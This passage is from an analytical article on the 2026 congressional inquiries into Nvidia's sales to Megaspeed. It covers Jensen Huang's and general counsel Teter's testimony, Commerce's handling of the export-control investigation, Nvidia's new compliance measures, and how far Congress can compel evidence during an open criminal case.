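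Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the Foreign Affairs and China committees, have focused on Nvidia. With the senior Democrats on their committees, they questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Teter for nine hours the next day, and later published both transcripts. They want to know whether Nvidia had a working compliance system and whether Jensen Huang used the company to help Alice Huang. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), the two chairmen accused him of "willful blindness" and urged Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

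The Senate Banking Committee is also examining the government's conduct. Hours after Huang's House interview, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Lutnick to preserve Commerce's records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Scott also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025.

That list could help to divide the blame between Commerce and Nvidia. Nvidia told the Financial Times in November that it had stopped supplying Megaspeed even though no such letter covered the company. If the list confirms that there was no letter, Commerce never used its quickest means of stopping the deliveries. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on Foreign Affairs, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia of its security concerns, though the May 2025 request for sales records was already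 a strong hint of them.

Scott told Huang at the public hearing on 3 December that he would also demand that Nvidia preserve its documents, "no matter how tangential", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Huang told the House that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted those with President Trump, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). People often delete messages for innocent reasons, but investigators could have to get any deleted messages from the other people in his conversations.

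Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is asking about Nvidia's donations to Trump's White House ballroom. His subcommittee found that the company committed $5 million in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later, Inquisitr reports. Those dates are close to the reported pause in the Megaspeed investigation, but Blumenthal suspects a link between the donations and Trump's later decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China. Huang says the two are unrelated.

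### How Teter came to approach Commerce

Teter's account begins with a 2025 email about a meeting. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Jensen Huang and senior Nvidia executives Raymond Teh and Jay Puri had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed. He spoke to a Megaspeed lawyer and Alice Huang, "probably" within days. Shortly afterwards he told Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue", and Kessler directed him to the relevant enforcement officials, who declined to tell him about their investigation.

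The committee's Republican majority wrote this summary, so "directed" may be its word and not Teter's. But the sequence closely matches the Times report. Given that sequence, it is unlikely that Teter invented Kessler's permission in his emails to the agents, or that he had called Kessler about something else without mentioning Megaspeed.

This reflects better on Teter than on Kessler. A lawyer who asks an agency head whom to talk to, and then talks to those people, has done nothing very surprising. Kessler had more reason to be careful, because he was sending a witness's lawyer to agents who were still investigating. Teter's testimony does not show what Kessler expected or whether Kessler himself told Teter anything about the case.

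The testimony also makes Nvidia's public explanation look incomplete. By his own account, Teter made the approach after his colleagues had met a customer's executive about her trouble with the Singapore police. Even so, he may well have wanted to help Commerce and understand the rules, as the company said.

The agents would have been even more wary if they had known that Teter had just spoken to Alice Huang. A supplier that hears its customer is under investigation will naturally ask the customer about it, but it could also pass information back to the customer. The agents refused to brief Teter, so they gave him little to pass on. Congress could still establish whether he reported to Megaspeed afterwards, and what he said.

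Knowing the date of the meeting would also help. A meeting about Alice Huang's predicament would make most sense soon after Singapore's police interviewed her on 24 June 2025. That would put Teter's conversation with Kessler in the summer, some weeks before the August emails. But the meeting could have been earlier, because the police investigation began in February and Teter remembers first hearing of Huang in the spring or summer.

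Teter may not have known everything behind the request. Mast told CNN he believed Teter was "truthfully not aware" of the affair, according to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026). Teter testified that he had "personal feelings" about Huang's return as chief executive, partly because he thought Huang had withheld information from him. That resentment is understandable, but both it and his own exposure as the person who contacted Commerce give him reason to distance himself from Huang.

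Teter and Kessler kept working together after the Megaspeed case reportedly moved. Around early 2026, Teter said, Kessler sent him draft security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into a common position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with several US agencies.

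Regulators often consult industry about licence conditions, but they less often have a seller collect the views of the foreign buyers the conditions are meant to constrain. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary was also one of Megaspeed's most important customers. These facts help explain why some officials worried about how Kessler's dealings with Nvidia would look at a trial, but they don't show that he interfered with the investigation.

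### Where Huang and Teter disagree

After Teter's interview, reporters asked Mast whether the lawyer had contradicted Huang. "Absolutely", he said, but in Paoletto's account he named no specific contradiction. Nvidia did not address Mast's claim in its reply, which said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's and that the company appreciated the chance to engage with Congress.

Huang and Teter disagree about who was responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said Huang repeatedly named Teter, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). Teter denied having "ultimate control" and called compliance a "team and companywide effort", though he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team. Meeks, who said Teter had spoken of about 52 people, concluded that nobody was really in charge. The reporting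 line partly supports Huang, but a lawyer can supervise a department without having the final say over a sale that the sales and finance departments want.

Teter and Huang also disagree about when Huang learned that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away", and that Huang accepted the decision. Huang had said the day before that he did not know until "quite a bit later" and that "nobody asked me". If Teter is right, Huang knew by October 2025 that his own lawyers no longer trusted Megaspeed. It would be difficult to prove that either man lied, because both were recalling what may have been a brief exchange a year earlier.

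Huang said Megaspeed was a small customer by then. Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia, but its known purchases were only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue over the same period. Huang may also have been thinking of direct sales, since Megaspeed bought much of its hardware from server makers.

Nvidia's own statements have added to the doubt about whether the ban began in June or October 2025. Teter, who says October, testified that Nvidia had not given the US government the June date, and suggested that officials may have "read it in the reporting". But Nvidia's spokesperson gave the June date to the Financial Times in November 2026. If the departments took their date from the press, their joint statement does not independently confirm it. Rather than rely on memory, Congress could check Nvidia's records, which should show when Megaspeed was added to the no-sell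 list.

Teter added that Nvidia had blocked Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and, since November, companies in Alice Huang's wider network. He also indicated that Nvidia might not have told its server makers about the block. The committee's summary does not make clear whether he meant only the later block or the one on Megaspeed too. If he meant both, a server maker could have delivered the chips that reached Malaysia in November 2025 without knowing that Nvidia had blocked the customer.

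### What Huang said about smuggling

Huang's position on Megaspeed softened within three days. His prepared statement for the House on 1 December said that, to the best of his knowledge, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, he said only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so. He added that recent media reports had raised further questions and that Nvidia had teams looking into the matter.

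The second version is easier to defend because it would remain true even if investigators later found Megaspeed's servers in Shanghai. Neither version is good evidence of where the chips are. Huang told the House that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence of smuggling, but Teter acknowledged that the company's staff had not checked every chip.

Huang conceded more about smuggling in general. Meeks said that Huang agreed under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China, and Huang repeated this in public two days later. He told the House that there were "too many points of leakages" between Nvidia's factories and the data centres that use its chips. This description is fair, but Nvidia chose to sell through that supply chain.

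Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the House committees' count, which makes the rest of his testimony less useful. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how much it had earned from them. A chief executive with 60 direct reports might well not know those figures. His not knowing the reason for the ban is harder to understand, because by Teter's account he had attended a meeting about the Singapore investigation of Megaspeed's top executive.

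### Nvidia's new safeguards

Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new positions. The board has set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and Nvidia's chief security officer will report directly to Huang. The company also cites its Fleet Intelligence tracking system.

A compliance officer could have connected several warnings: Megaspeed's lack of reported revenue in 2023, the official queries of late 2024 and the rush of orders the following spring. Each has an innocent explanation, but an officer with the power to stop sales might have held back the spring orders until somebody had visited the data centres.

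On 17 November, while Huang was out of his job, the board said the officer would report to Colette Kress, the interim chief executive. When it reinstated Huang six days later, it said the officer would instead report to the board's corporate governance committee. That is an improvement for a case like this one, because an officer who reported to Huang might have had to question him about a customer without knowing that its executive was his lover.

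If the intelligence job includes investigating who customers are, it could help with a different weakness. Someone who compared Megaspeed's filings with what the company did might have noticed that Alice Huang still seemed to run it after officially stepping down as managing director. Finding a hidden Chinese owner, if there is one, would be much harder.

The board committee might have discovered the contact with Commerce if Nvidia had needed the committee's approval before asking officials about a customer under investigation. A director could then have asked who wanted the information and why. Huang mentions no such rule in his statement. Directors also depend heavily on what managers tell them, and Huang had told neither the board nor Teter about the affair.

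Fleet Intelligence might have added little here, though it looks most relevant to missing chips. When Nvidia described the software in December 2025, installing it was optional, and a smuggler would presumably choose not to. The software also cannot report from a server that is switched off. If tens of thousands of chips were not reporting, Nvidia could not have told whether they were in crates in Malaysia or in a data centre in China that had disabled the tool. Even so, if Megaspeed had agreed to enrol everything it bought, several months without reports would have given Nvidia a strong reason to inspect the warehouses.

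A simpler measure could have done more than any of these. If Nvidia told its server makers which companies were on its no-sell list and required them not to sell to those companies, a blocked customer could not easily buy the same chips elsewhere.

### What Congress can compel during a criminal case

Congress can ask about events that are still under investigation. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Senate committee's power to summon a witness for its inquiry into the Justice Department's failure to prosecute suspected wrongdoing. Two years later, in *Sinclair v. United States*, it held that an oil executive could not refuse to answer senators merely because the same matters were before the courts.

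Individuals can still refuse to answer if the answers might incriminate them. A committee can overcome this with a two-thirds vote and a court order giving the witness immunity. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony or any lead that comes from it, which can make a prosecution fail. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Lawmakers who want Megaspeed's managers in prison therefore have good reason to consult prosecutors before offering anyone immunity.

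The Justice Department normally refuses to give Congress files from open cases. When Attorney General Robert Jackson refused to give FBI reports to a House committee in 1941, he argued that disclosure would help suspects, expose informants and harm people who might be innocent. Congress has never fully accepted this policy, and the two sides usually bargain over particular documents. Grand jury material is harder for Congress to get, because federal rules limit who may receive it and make no exception for ordinary congressional oversight.

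Grand jury secrecy protects what happens before the grand jury but doesn't cover every document a prosecutor has collected. ABC News has reported, citing sources, that the Justice Department subpoenaed Nvidia in a chip-smuggling investigation. Congress could demand the same sales records directly from Nvidia.

Lawmakers also have an unusual right to some of Commerce's files. Under the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4820), the department must give information it has obtained under the export control laws to the committees responsible for them if either the chairman or the senior minority member asks. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, could request Nvidia's Megaspeed records without a Republican vote. The provision is less likely to cover the orders restricting the agents or Kessler's reply to them, because these are internal messages rather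 than information Commerce obtained from a company. A committee would probably need a subpoena for those.

The tax investigation of Hunter Biden, which two agents said prosecutors had slowed, suggests how officials might answer Congress without revealing evidence. The House Ways and Means Committee (2024) published an interview with an Internal Revenue Service official from its inquiry into that case. At the start of the interview, a lawyer for the agency said it was difficult to "write rules of the road" when a committee's subject overlapped with an ongoing criminal investigation. David Weiss, the prosecutor, also testified to Congress while the case was open, explaining what authority he had but declining to discuss the evidence. Officials could likewise give the date of the Justice Department's request to pause the Megaspeed case and say who issued the orders to the agents.

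### Lutnick's hearing

The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, Mollman and Feldman report. Ignoring it would be embarrassing, but the Senate would struggle to force him to comply. It could refer him for criminal contempt, but the referral would go to a US attorney who works for Todd Blanche. The law that lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in civil court generally excludes officials who refuse by citing an authorised governmental privilege. Such disputes can continue after the officials involved have left office. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012 over documents about a gun-trafficking operation, and the parties settled the resulting lawsuit only in 2019.

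Lutnick is perhaps more likely to attend and say he cannot discuss an open case. He would have trouble giving that answer to every question, since his department has already published a timeline of the investigation. Kessler could tell the committee more, because he spoke to Teter, received the emails the agents forwarded, and would know whether he or someone above him gave the two orders.

Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, is trying to find out whether the government had opened a serious counterintelligence investigation when a memo from the secretary of state warned of a security risk. He said he still did not know after a private meeting with Huang. Huang says US officials never gave him a defensive briefing about Alice Huang. They might have kept quiet to protect a secret investigation, or there might have been no serious investigation. The answer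 also bears on why the case moved. If the FBI did open an investigation in the autumn of 2025, that might explain the pause even if Teter's emails had no effect.
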